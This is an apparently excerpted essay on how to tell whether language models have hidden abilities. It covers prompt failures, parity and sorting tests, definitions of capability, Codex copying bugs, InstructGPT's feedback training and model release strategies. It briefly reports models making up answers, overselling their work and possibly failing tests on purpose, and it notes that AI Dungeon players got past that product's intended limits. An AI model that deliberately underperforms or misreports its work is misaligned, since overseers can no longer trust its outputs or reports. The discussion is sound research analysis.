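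The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Gwern was asking whether GPT-3 had the knowledge, and the best result matters most for answering that. Marcus and Davis were more interested in whether GPT-3 could be trusted to use that knowledge, and an ordinary user's failures are good evidence about that.

### How much a failure is worth

Gwern's statement is about proof. Failures can still be evidence, and sometimes strong evidence, that a model lacks an ability. Suppose that before testing, the probability that the model has the ability is q. If it does, each good prompt has a probability p of succeeding. If it doesn't, no prompt succeeds. After n independent failures,

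p(has the ability | n failures) = q(1 − p)ⁿ / [q(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − q]

These are the results when the odds are even to begin with (q = 50%):

| Chance that a good prompt works | After 5 failures | After 20 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 11% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 49% | 45% | 27% |

Twenty failed prompts are fairly convincing evidence that a model lacks an ability if one good prompt in ten would reveal the ability when present, but they mean little if only one in a hundred would. The conclusion also depends on how likely the ability seemed before testing. Someone who was 90% sure that the model had the ability, and thought that one good prompt in ten would reveal it, would still be 52% sure after 20 failures.

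A tester rarely knows p. They might be able to estimate it by counting how many reasonable prompts fail on similar tasks that the model can do. But the abilities that are hardest to find may well have an unusually low p.

Real prompts are also not independent. Someone who rewords a question 20 times will probably keep many of the same features, such as asking for an immediate answer. If GPT-3 needs to write out its working to get the answer right, all 20 versions will fail for the same reason. In a long session, each answer becomes part of the next prompt, so one silly answer makes others more likely.

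Suppose there is a 50% chance that a tester's prompts all share a flaw that makes them useless, and that otherwise each works 10% of the time if the model has the ability. If the model is initially as likely to have the ability as not, 20 failures reduce the probability that it does to 36%, compared with 11% if a shared flaw were impossible. More failures of the same kind could never bring it below 33%. The tester would learn much more by trying something different, such as asking the model to write out its steps, than by rewording the question again.

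### The parity test

One of GPT-3's clearest failures came from Gwern's own experiments with the parity task, which is to decide whether the number of 1s in a string of digits is odd or even. The string 1101 has three 1s, so the answer is odd. An answer to the LessWrong question *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task* describes the test. The digits had spaces between them so that none would be hidden when GPT-3 split the text into tokens. GPT-3 usually just copied the previous line. Its probabilities for 0 and 1 were about 50:50, and Gwern reported that they barely changed however many examples the prompt contained.

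This is better evidence than a list of wrong answers because GPT-3's probabilities could have shown even a slight tendency towards the right answer when the sampled text didn't. The prompts also varied in the number of examples, and adding examples often helps.

But parity is an unusually unforgiving task, because changing a single digit changes the answer. If a model misreads each digit with probability e, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the parity of n digits right is

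p(correct) = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

A model that read 90% of digits correctly would be right about whether a 12-digit binary string has an odd or even number of 1s only 53% of the time. So GPT-3 may have been processing some of the digits even though its probabilities were near 50:50.

All of the prompts also asked for the answer immediately, which limits how much computation the model can do first. *Your Context Is Not an Array* (2024) points out that a model that writes out its steps only has to keep track of the parity so far. For 1101, it would write 1, 0, 0, 1, changing the value whenever it reads a 1. The LessWrong answer had already suggested trying something like this. Other users soon reported that GPT-3 could nearly do the task when they had it work through the digits, although it still made mistakes.

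Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, tested code-davinci-002, a later model from the GPT-3 family, with prompts that explained every step of a calculation in detail. Without any change to its weights, the model made about a tenth as many errors on long parity problems as it did with the best earlier method.

In one set of experiments with addition, a prompt that wrote out the steps in a short format did extremely badly, but adding more detail to the same format raised the score substantially. A tester who had tried written steps only once, in the short format, might have concluded that they didn't help.

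It is less clear that the model already knew how to do these tasks. When Zhou and colleagues put the same kind of error into every step of the addition examples, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The model was evidently following the procedure in the prompt rather than one it had already learned. If parity works the same way, the hidden ability was to carry out a long procedure accurately, and the prompt supplied the procedure. A success by code-davinci-002 also does not prove that the 2020 model could have done the same.

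Immediate answers are still a weakness. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, without tools and with a fixed prompt for each task. It gave the correct parity for every string of up to four digits but got 11000 wrong. This is much better than GPT-3, which was right about half the time, but worse than one would expect from a model that can write complex physics simulations.

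The conclusion that GPT-3 can't do parity was therefore too broad to draw from the 2020 test, at least for the GPT-3 family, but the narrower claim that GPT-3 can't give the parity of a string immediately after seeing examples has held up well.

### Saying what was tried

No number of failures can refute the claim that a model has a hidden ability, because defenders of Gwern's principle can blame every failure on the prompt. One could object that this makes statements of inability unfalsifiable, but a single success would refute the claim that no prompt works.

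This complaint is still fair when someone answers every failure with "you used the wrong prompt", because no failed test could disprove that claim. After enough varied attempts, they should have to produce a prompt that works. Gwern did not treat every failure this way, and accepted that the parity result showed no trace of learning from the examples.

It is better to limit a negative claim to the effort that was made. A tester can report that a named model, with these prompts, settings and tools, did no better than chance after this many attempts. Other people can then repeat the test, or refute a broader conclusion by finding a prompt that works. In 2020, a commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* made a similar proposal, in which testers would write down a precise prompting method, including when to stop, and independent investigators would measure how reliably it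 worked. Another suggestion, from the Hacker News discussion, was that an assessment should count the effort and intelligence needed to get a result, so that a success after hours of careful prompting isn't treated the same as one on the first try.

Sato's study makes a limited claim, despite its title. It defines a model's "zero-error horizon" as the largest problem size up to which the model makes no mistakes on a given task with a given prompt, when it always chooses the most likely token. GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication was 126. It correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Anyone with access to the model can check that failure.

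The horizon also depends on the prompt. The horizon of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, ranged from 26 to 43 across five wordings of the multiplication question. Sato advises people who need a reliable calculation to test several prompts and go by the lowest result. The highest result is more relevant for someone worried about what a model might be able to do.

Comparisons between models need the same care. After their long prompt more than doubled a GPT-3 score on logic puzzles, Jojic and colleagues asked whether a model that does worse than another on some task might just need a better prompt. Testers can reduce this risk by putting similar effort into prompting each model and reporting that effort.

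Limited statements are less informative than people usually want. A developer who knows that a model failed with 50 prompts still doesn't know what thousands of users will find after release. Testing more varied prompts can narrow that gap, and fine-tuning is often a stronger test because it doesn't depend on anyone guessing the right words.

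## Does a success show that the ability belongs to the model?

Gwern's argument treats one success as proof of an ability, as long as it wasn't luck or some other false sign. That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options and picks one at random. If a tester tries ten prompts, and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one right answer is

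1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%

A tester who asks only whether any prompt works would credit this model with knowing the answers to nearly the whole exam.

Using one prompt for every question reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On a 20-question test, a guessing model gets five right on average. But if a tester tries ten prompts on the whole test, the best one will get eight or more right about two-thirds of the time, and eight right is a score of 40%, which looks like a modest ability. The tester can check by running the winning prompt on 20 new questions, where a guessing model will again average five.

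Luck matters much less when answers are hard to guess, so one working program is good evidence of an ability, while one correct multiple-choice answer is almost none. But a model doesn't have an ability just because it could possibly succeed. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing any text, including the correct answer to any question, but nobody would say it has the ability to answer them all.

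How often a model must succeed to count as having an ability is partly a matter of choice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as out of reach if the model's chance of success is below about 2.3%. A model with a 2.3% chance would fail 128 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 128 failures can't rule out a lower chance. The paper counts a task as feasible only above a second, higher threshold, meant to exclude lucky guesses, and puts tasks between the two thresholds in neither category.

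### Memorised answers and borrowed ones

Harding and Sharadin also describe an imaginary vase expert named Kevin, who separates genuine Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin has already seen these vases with their labels, his success shows that he can recognise them, not that he can detect a forgery.

Researchers testing GPT-4's causal reasoning found that it had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects. A model can also use a shortcut without having seen the questions. BERT, an earlier language model, scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using simple rules, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. Its scores fell when researchers tested it on examples for which these rules gave the wrong answer.

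New questions are therefore the best check, particularly ones where memory or a shortcut would lead to the wrong answer. They are harder to write when a developer keeps the training data private, because outsiders can't confirm that they are new. Memorised knowledge can still be useful when the same cases come up again, as it would be for Kevin if he worked for an auctioneer who sold only vases he had seen.

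A prompt can also supply the answer. Harding and Sharadin give the example of telling a model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asking for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly without doing the addition. Changing 23 to 24 would reveal this, because the model would still output 57 when the correct answer is 58.

Real prompts are rarely this blatant, but many give some help. For instance, when Robertson pointed out to GPT-3 that it had left out a carry, the correction contained part of the solution.

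### When a person does the choosing

Nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, raised a related worry about prompts that a person has improved by trial and error. The person uses their own knowledge of the language and the task to diagnose failures and write better prompts, so the test measures the person and the model together. Nostalgebraist accepted that a prompt which works on every version of a task is good evidence that the model can do it, but questioned how much the model could do without the person.

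People also choose which outputs to show. Gwern reported reading 50 to 100 poems by the largest GPT-2 to find a good one, but about three to five by GPT-3. Someone who saw only the chosen poems might think the models were equally good. Publishing the number of rejected outputs, as Gwern did, makes the selection much less misleading.

Researchers also select prompts, sometimes using many more solved examples than the prompt itself contains. A "five-example" result depends on more than five examples if someone used hundreds of others to find the wording. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how much these extra examples matter.

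They tested nine models, from 82 million parameters to the full GPT-3, on 41 types of fact, such as where people were born. For each type they had five solved examples and an average of 12 possible wordings. One way they chose a wording was cross-validation:

1. Put four of the five examples in the prompt and see how probable the model finds the fifth answer.
2. Repeat until each example has been left out once.
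3. Choose the wording that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall.

They also tried a method that predicts each example from the ones before it. On average, wordings chosen by either method scored 5 to 7 points below the best wording. With the full GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for choosing at random. For most of the smaller models, the wording it chose had only about a 56% chance of doing better than an average one.

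The same problem affected ADAPET, a method that trains a model on a few examples. Its performance fell by 2 to 10% when researchers could use only those examples to choose its settings. Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated what language models could do with a few examples.

This objection is strong against the claim that a user with five examples can expect the published scores, but much weaker against the claim that the model has a hidden ability. No general wording for asking about birthplaces contains the fact that Dante was born in Florence, so a model that names the right city for many people under the best wording must have stored a lot of birthplaces. Some of the 5-to-7-point gap may be luck, though, because Perez and colleagues appear to have chosen and scored the best wording on the same questions.

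If anything, the result makes hidden abilities more likely, because someone who carefully tests a dozen reasonable wordings on a few examples will usually miss the best one. Perez and colleagues also found that choosing a wording became less reliable as models grew. With the full GPT-3, the chosen wording sometimes did far worse than the average wording.

### Could GPT-3 sort a list?

If a success passes all these checks but only with one kind of prompt, it is still unclear whether the model has the ability. Nostalgebraist, who had read tens of thousands of samples from language models, saw "no single, stable trove of skills" in them. The models got the same fact right, then wrong, then right again.

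A commenter who writes as janus agreed, and described an experiment in which GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers. It sorted 28% of the lists correctly when given an instruction in ordinary English, 50% when given ten solved examples, and 76% when the prompt had no examples but imitated the documentation of a Python program. The comment gives no sample size. But five different numbers can be arranged in 120 ways, so random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time and is unlikely to explain even the 28%.

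One interpretation, roughly janus's, is that GPT-3 had learned to sort but couldn't always use the skill. The Python prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so the additional successes had to come from the model. But janus also wondered whether the other prompts triggered a different, worse strategy.

Nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 had no general sorting procedure. Programming tutorials often print a short list before and after sorting it. A model trained on many of these might combine them in a way that usually sorts a short list of small numbers, without having learned that a list can be longer or contain something else. The Python prompt would then work best because it looks most like a tutorial. Nostalgebraist took the uneven sorting results as a sign of this, since GPT-3's grammar was reliable almost everywhere.

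Testing the model on longer lists, and on lists of words or dates, could help distinguish the two readings. A general procedure should still work fairly well on them, while habits picked up from tutorials should fail quickly.

In later informal tests on other base models, imitating Python didn't help. One model sorted five-number lists easily with any of the prompts. On ten-number lists, it was right about 60% of the time with no examples, whether or not the prompt imitated Python, but only about 25% of the time after 32 solved examples, so the prompt still mattered a great deal. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, showed no meaningful gaps between prompts and made no mistakes until lists reached about 40 items. There are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways to arrange 40 items, so memories of short lists can hardly explain its accuracy. This is decent evidence that Mixtral learned something general, but it doesn't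 show what GPT-3 was doing.

### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin think that most people who work on language models already define ability in roughly the same way. On this definition, a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions, which include the prompt and the sampling settings. This is close to Gwern's view, with reliability added. But Kevin could pass that test from memory, so Harding and Sharadin add trying to the definition. In their "conditional analysis", a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

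"Trying" here doesn't require intentions. It means that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. They propose checking this by changing the prompt in two ways:

- **A change that matters to the task should change the output.** If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should give a different answer.
- **A change that doesn't matter should leave it alone.** Replacing "23 + 34" with "the sum of 23 and 34" should give the same answer.

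The tester discards outputs that fail the check and measures how often the rest are correct. For sorting, the tester could replace one of the numbers, then reword the instruction.

This separates two causes of a low score. If only attempts can succeed, then

p(correct) = p(tries) × p(correct | tries)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-3 sorts correctly in 80% of its attempts. If it attempted to sort 35% of the time with the English instruction, 62.5% with the ten examples and 95% with the Python prompt, it would score exactly 28%, 50% and 76%, even though its sorting skill was the same with all three.

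Something like this did happen with translation. When janus looked at the outputs of zero-shot prompts, many of the failures were blank lines or more French rather than bad translations. It seems less likely for the sorting test, because it is hard to see why GPT-3 would leave more than a third of the lists unattempted after seeing ten solved examples. The quality of its attempts probably varied as well.

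Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only one suitable kind of prompt, so by that standard GPT-3 could still sort five-number lists if 76% is reliable enough. That doesn't tell us whether it had a general procedure for sorting. Harding and Sharadin accept that their check can't distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same outputs, and suggest that researchers may have to look inside the model.

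Someone could also abuse this definition by dismissing every failure as a case of the model not trying, which would make almost any model look capable. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by having testers decide on the check in advance. They also advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

### Comparisons with people

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. One of their examples of an unfair comparison is a study in which people beat language models at making verbs agree with distant nouns in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models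 did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

A sorting contest between people and a base model would be unfair in the same way. A person told to sort five numbers knows that somebody wants them sorted, while a base model only has a text to continue, so its score of 28% is weak evidence about whether people are better at sorting.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's method because people don't use it. They judge a method by whether it is general and flexible. A giant table of memorised sums wouldn't count as competence at addition, because it couldn't handle a new sum, but an unfamiliar procedure that worked on new sums would count. If Nostalgebraist was right, GPT-3's sorting fell between these two cases, because it handled new lists but perhaps only short ones.

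The two readings of the sorting test may both be true. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks, trained on arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, that had learned a general method but still made mistakes because memorised answers interfered with it. Further training removed the memorised answers. GPT-3 could similarly have had a decent sorting procedure alongside some weaker habits, with the prompt affecting which it used, but we can't tell from its scores alone.

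### Ability and reliability

A success is good evidence of ability when guessing would rarely produce it, the question is new to the model, and the prompt doesn't supply the solution. The prompt should also work on questions that nobody used to choose it, with the failures counted. Kojima and colleagues' result on arithmetic word problems largely meets this standard. They put the same sentence after every question, the answers were numbers, and they counted every output. They compared several wordings, but a lucky choice among them couldn't plausibly explain a gain of 61 points.

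Even if the ability belongs to the model, it may not be reliable. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates ability from reliability by giving a model several attempts at each task. For example, two models could each make four attempts at ten tasks and succeed in 24 of their 40 attempts. One solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. The other solves nine tasks at least once but none of them every time. Both have a pass rate of 60%, but the second model can solve more tasks and is less reliable.

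The purpose of the test determines which of these is important, as in Gwern's dispute with Marcus and Davis. *SortBench* (2025) gives every model one plain instruction, because a basic ability like sorting shouldn't require a specially written prompt. That is a reasonable test of reliability, but it would be a poor way to find out whether GPT-3 could sort at all. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, success in a single situation may be enough to cause concern.

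## Why did safety researchers see unused ability as an alignment problem?

A base model's most likely continuation of a prompt isn't always the best answer it could give. People write plenty of bad advice and faulty code, and a good predictor has to reproduce both.

In an example from the slides for a 2022 Princeton course, someone asked GPT-3 for great investments with no risk at all. GPT-3 recommended gold, silver and cryptocurrencies after a prompt in the style of a conspiracy theorist, and buying a house after a prompt in the style of a blog post. The question was the same both times, so the difference came from the kind of writing GPT-3 was continuing.

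Some safety researchers saw unused ability as an alignment problem. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want, which is different from making it more capable.

### Better prediction would not fix it

In July 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued on LessWrong that alignment would soon limit how useful GPT-3 and its successors could be. He treated predicting human writing well as a matter of capability. But for the model to be useful, human writing that begins with the user's prompt also has to be likely to contain what the user wants, and he considered this an alignment problem.

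Wentworth's test was whether a better predictor would solve the problem. If GPT-3 gets a sum wrong in a list of correct sums, a better predictor would get it right. But given the conspiracy prompt, a better predictor would just write more convincing conspiracy theories. Wentworth expected capability to remain the main limit for a while, but developers already knew how to improve it with larger models and more data, and they had no comparable method for alignment. He also expected the problem to get harder once models' knowledge exceeded people's, since a model that imitates human writing is unlikely to write what no human could.

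One commenter worried that "the alignment problem" was coming to mean any difference between a system and the ideal one. They thought text completion was just the form in which OpenAI happened to offer GPT-3, and that the company could probably get better results than clever prompts within a few months by collecting feedback from users.

Wentworth replied that feedback trains a model to predict the labels people give, which can differ from what they want. If people sometimes label a bad answer as good, the model that predicts their labels best will learn to give that bad answer. Both sides turned out to be partly right when OpenAI tried training on feedback.

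### Advice that GPT-3 might be able to give

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a broader case in 2021. GPT-3's training data included a vast amount about symptoms and remedies, so the model might be able to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. In practice it wrote as if it were a random internet user, which Cotra called "a strange improv game". Cotra wanted researchers to train models like this to be as helpful as they could be, without making them larger.

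The people who train a model may not be able to recognise its best answers. Cotra suggested practising for this on tasks where the model is better than one group of people but worse than another. For example, researchers could have expert programmers train a model to write short functions, then look for a way that people who can't program could train it equally well. If they found one, it might still work when no expert is good enough to check the model.

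A commenter questioned whether GPT-3 had the knowledge to give good medical advice. It might have learned many things that people say about medicine without learning which are true. Trainers would then have to supply the truth, which would add an ability instead of drawing one out. Another participant answered that a model has to imitate what writers know in order to predict what they write. The first commenter guessed that the truth lay between the two extremes. That seems reasonable, and Cotra's evidence from prompts only suggested that GPT-3 could do better.

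### Codex and the definition of misalignment

Chen and colleagues made the idea testable in their 2021 paper on Codex. They informally call a system misaligned if people want it to do a task that it is "capable" of doing but "chooses" not to do. A system that fails because it lacks the ability is just incompetent.

They also give more exact conditions. A model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it is capable of both of the following:

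- outputting A
- telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model counts as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by prompting it better, changing its internals directly, or fine-tuning it on much less data than its original training used. It also counts as capable if it can do another task that requires this one.

Codex's training on code exceeds the limit on fine-tuning, since it used 100 billion tokens, a third as many as GPT-3's original training used. By this standard, Codex's success at programming doesn't show that GPT-3 could already program.

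Chen and colleagues said that their definition had various problems. One, which a commenter on LessWrong pointed out, is that it is unclear what A and B stand for. If A is one exact program, the model has to be able to write that program, and being able to write another that works just as well isn't enough.

### Bugs in, bugs out

To test Codex for misalignment, Chen and colleagues took 158 programming problems from HumanEval and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for 30 of them. They then gave Codex each problem with no examples, after three other problems with correct solutions, or after three with buggy solutions.

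The bugs were ones that programmers often make. One function was meant to sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but a single wrong letter in the code made it sort the whole sentence instead. It still worked if the sentence had only one word.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. It also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

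We would expect all of this from a good predictor. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and get 90% of problems right, while the rest get 60% right. With no examples in the prompt, a perfect predictor would write correct code 75% of the time, the average of the two. Three correct solutions in the prompt would raise the chance that the programmer is careful to 77%, so the predictor would write correct code 83% of the time. Three buggy ones would lower that chance to under 2%, and it would write correct code only 60% of the time. The predictor could match the careful programmers on every problem, but it would do so only if the prompt left no doubt that a careful programmer was writing.

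The gap in code correctness between the two kinds of prompt grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models in the experiment still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. Chen and colleagues concluded that the problem would probably persist and might get worse if developers trained larger models on more data.

The gap could grow with model size even if larger models were no more inclined to copy bugs. If buggy examples always spoiled a fifth of a model's correct solutions, the gap would be 2 percentage points for a model that normally solves 10% of problems and 10 points for one that normally solves 50%. The growing gap is still good evidence that making models larger didn't remove the problem.

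The buggy prompts may also have confused Codex, leaving it unable to write good code. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because Codex's training data contained plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug. More seriously, they did not test whether Codex could detect when a user wanted correct code. They assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction. This is plausible, but their conclusion that Codex was misaligned depends on this assumption.

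### Does a text predictor choose anything?

Words like "chooses" seem to attribute intentions to a program that predicts text. Chen and colleagues raised this doubt themselves, noting that researchers often call a model aligned if it intends to do what the user wants, but that it is unclear whether a model like Codex intends anything. They put "chooses" in quotation marks and wrote that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help.

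The researchers' exact conditions for misalignment don't require a model to have intentions. They refer only to what the model outputs, what the user would prefer, and what the model does after a change to its prompt or weights. Someone who thinks Codex has no intentions can still check whether it writes better code when its prompt contains correct examples.

This makes the definition easy to test, but it groups together very different problems. Codex copied bugs because buggy code is usually followed by more buggy code. A model that failed a test on purpose would meet the same conditions, but would be much more worrying. In a LessWrong discussion of the definition, one participant preferred to call a model aligned only if it is motivated to help people. On that view, a pure text predictor is also misaligned, because it has no such motivation.

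Researchers still separate misalignment from incompetence. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that OpenAI's current Codex, a much later system with the same name, oversells its work less than Anthropic's models do but is less competent at tasks that are vague or hard to check. The comparison is based on one person's use of the models, mostly on very difficult tasks.

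### Training on what people prefer

If GPT-3 had abilities that it rarely used, a small amount of training might be enough to bring them out. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tried this at OpenAI with GPT-3 models of three sizes. They called the results InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such responses.
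2. The contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning made outputs with a high predicted reward more likely.

The reward model gives each output a score r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one output to the other:

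p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores two points higher than B, for example, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time.

The contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but comparing models of the same size gives better evidence of hidden ability. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples that encouraged it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to find that prompt, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap further.

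There are two good reasons to think that the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT mostly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had. First, it used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training: 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.) Second, InstructGPT also improved at tasks that were very rare in the new training data, such as answering questions about code and following instructions in other languages.

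One French prompt asked for a short story about a frog that time-travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, whereas InstructGPT began the story. GPT-3 evidently knew enough French to write the requests, and Ouyang and colleagues found that it could do such tasks with more careful prompting. Jozdien made the same point about instructions in general, in a reply to rpglover64 (2023) in *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*.

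### What else could explain the preference

People may prefer a model's answer for reasons other than the model's ability. About 57% of the prompts in OpenAI's data asked for brainstorming or open-ended writing. If the prompt asks for story ideas, people will usually prefer the answer from a small model that follows the instruction over one from a large model that ignores it, even if the large model is much more capable.

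*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested both kinds of model on a task with a clear right answer, which was to remove offensive words from a sentence. These are the percentages of correct answers, by approximate number of parameters:

| Model | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 38.5 |
| InstructGPT | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 35.6 |

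Model size mattered far more than training on feedback. An InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters almost always failed, while the largest GPT-3 succeeded more than a third of the time. The preference for a small InstructGPT is therefore not evidence that it could do what GPT-3 could.

Most of the prompts came from customers who were already using an early version of InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues thought that this probably also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results hardly changed when they used prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A separate group of contractors had similar preferences to the people who trained the models, so the models had not learned only their trainers' tastes.

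A more serious worry is that the training rewards answers that merely sound good. Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that when ChatGPT doesn't know something, the pressure to sound clear and helpful can lead it to make up an answer. Wentworth had given a similar warning in 2020.

The evidence on this from InstructGPT is mixed. When a task required the model to use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest InstructGPT model generated several theories and described more than one as supported by experts.

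Training on feedback can also hide abilities. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human feedback to make InstructGPT, its scores at first fell on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, but InstructGPT still translated worse than GPT-3. Someone who tested only InstructGPT, the model people preferred, would have underestimated how well GPT-3 could translate.

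## What does late discovery of abilities mean for releasing a model?

A developer must choose how to release a model before most users have tried it. If a user later finds a dangerous ability, the developer's options depend on that choice.

GPT-3 was an early sign of how much users might find. In June 2020, OpenAI began giving selected people access through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts to a model running on the developer's computers. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) invited them to "help us explore the strengths and limits of this technology".

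### Web pages from a description

In July 2020, Sharif Shameem posted a tool on Twitter that used GPT-3 to build a web page from a description. According to Business Insider, one description began "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons". Gwern describes another that asked for five buttons, each with a random colour and a number from 1 to 10, and reports that the code often worked or needed only minor fixes.

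Jordan Singer, a designer at the payments company Square, gave GPT-3 a few descriptions of phone apps along with matching code for the design program Figma. GPT-3 then wrote code for new apps, including one for sharing photos, and the code usually worked after a tweak or two. The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) reported that this surprised even GPT-3's designers.

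OpenAI apparently knew that GPT-3 could program a little, and users found out how much they could do with that ability. The tests in the GPT-3 paper included no programming, but Chen and colleagues write that OpenAI's early investigation had found that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from descriptions. They collected the code to train Codex in May 2020, the month before the API opened, and OpenAI's launch page demonstrated code completion.

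A formal test might not have revealed this ability. Chen and colleagues give GPT-3's score on HumanEval as 0%, though their chart names a 12-billion-parameter version, not the full model. HumanEval required a program to pass every test, whereas Shameem could fix small mistakes by hand and only needed a page that looked right.

Step-by-step reasoning is a clearer case of an ability that people found only after release. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-3 did not include step-by-step prompts, but players of AI Dungeon were using them within weeks of the model's release.

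### Three ways to release a model

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019 it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model because of concerns about misuse. It then published larger versions, followed by the full model that November.

In 2022, two groups released models about as large as GPT-3. Meta shared the weights of its largest OPT model with researchers who applied for them, and let anyone download the smaller ones. BigScience, an international research project, let anyone download BLOOM under a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses.

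| Model | Who got access | What the developer could do about a danger found later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Anyone, starting with the smallest version | Withhold the larger versions |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Approved users of OpenAI's API | Block a user or a use, or withdraw the model |
| OPT-175B (2022) | Researchers who applied for the weights | Refuse new applications |
| BLOOM (2022) | Anyone who accepted the licence | Enforce the licence against people it could identify |

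OpenAI said it chose an API for GPT-3 to bring in money, to let smaller businesses use a model that was expensive to run, and to make misuse easier to stop. The company admitted that it could not predict how people would use its models, so it wanted to broaden access gradually and be able to change that access later. It also reviewed each application before launch, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it.

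Late discovery is the strongest argument against publishing a model's weights. An API provider that learns of a dangerous ability can remove access to it, but nobody can recall every downloaded copy of a model. The developer may not even learn about the danger, because it can't see what users do with their copies. Users can also fine-tune the model without asking anyone.

But an API gives less control than this comparison suggests. AI Dungeon was supposed to offer only fantasy games. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that players who wrote the right inputs could use it to discuss anything. Withdrawing a model also helps only for a limited time if others can build one like it. About a year after GPT-3, companies in several countries began to announce models of similar size.

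### The case for openness

Outsiders find a model's faults as well as its dangers. In 2020, Jerome Pesenti, the head of Facebook's AI lab, called GPT-3 "unsafe" and pointed to racist and sexist text it had generated. He needed only the model's outputs to do this, but some research requires the weights. Researchers who have the weights can examine a model's internals, fine-tune it as they like, and repeat a study after the developer has retired the model. This is why much of the evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities comes from open models.

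Access through a company also depends on whom the company chooses. By September 2020, OpenAI had admitted very few of the tens of thousands of applicants to its academic programme. It had also refused access to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two of GPT-3's best-known critics.

According to Ganguli and colleagues, the largest language models that anyone could download for free in early 2022 had 6 to 20 billion parameters, while companies had models with over 100 billion. Many of the most surprising abilities appeared only in the largest models, so most academics couldn't study these abilities closely. OPT and BLOOM partly closed this gap within months.

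These are good reasons to publish weights when the worst plausible misuse is mild. They are weaker when a single misuse could do great harm, because finding a fault doesn't help much if nobody can fix the copies already in circulation.

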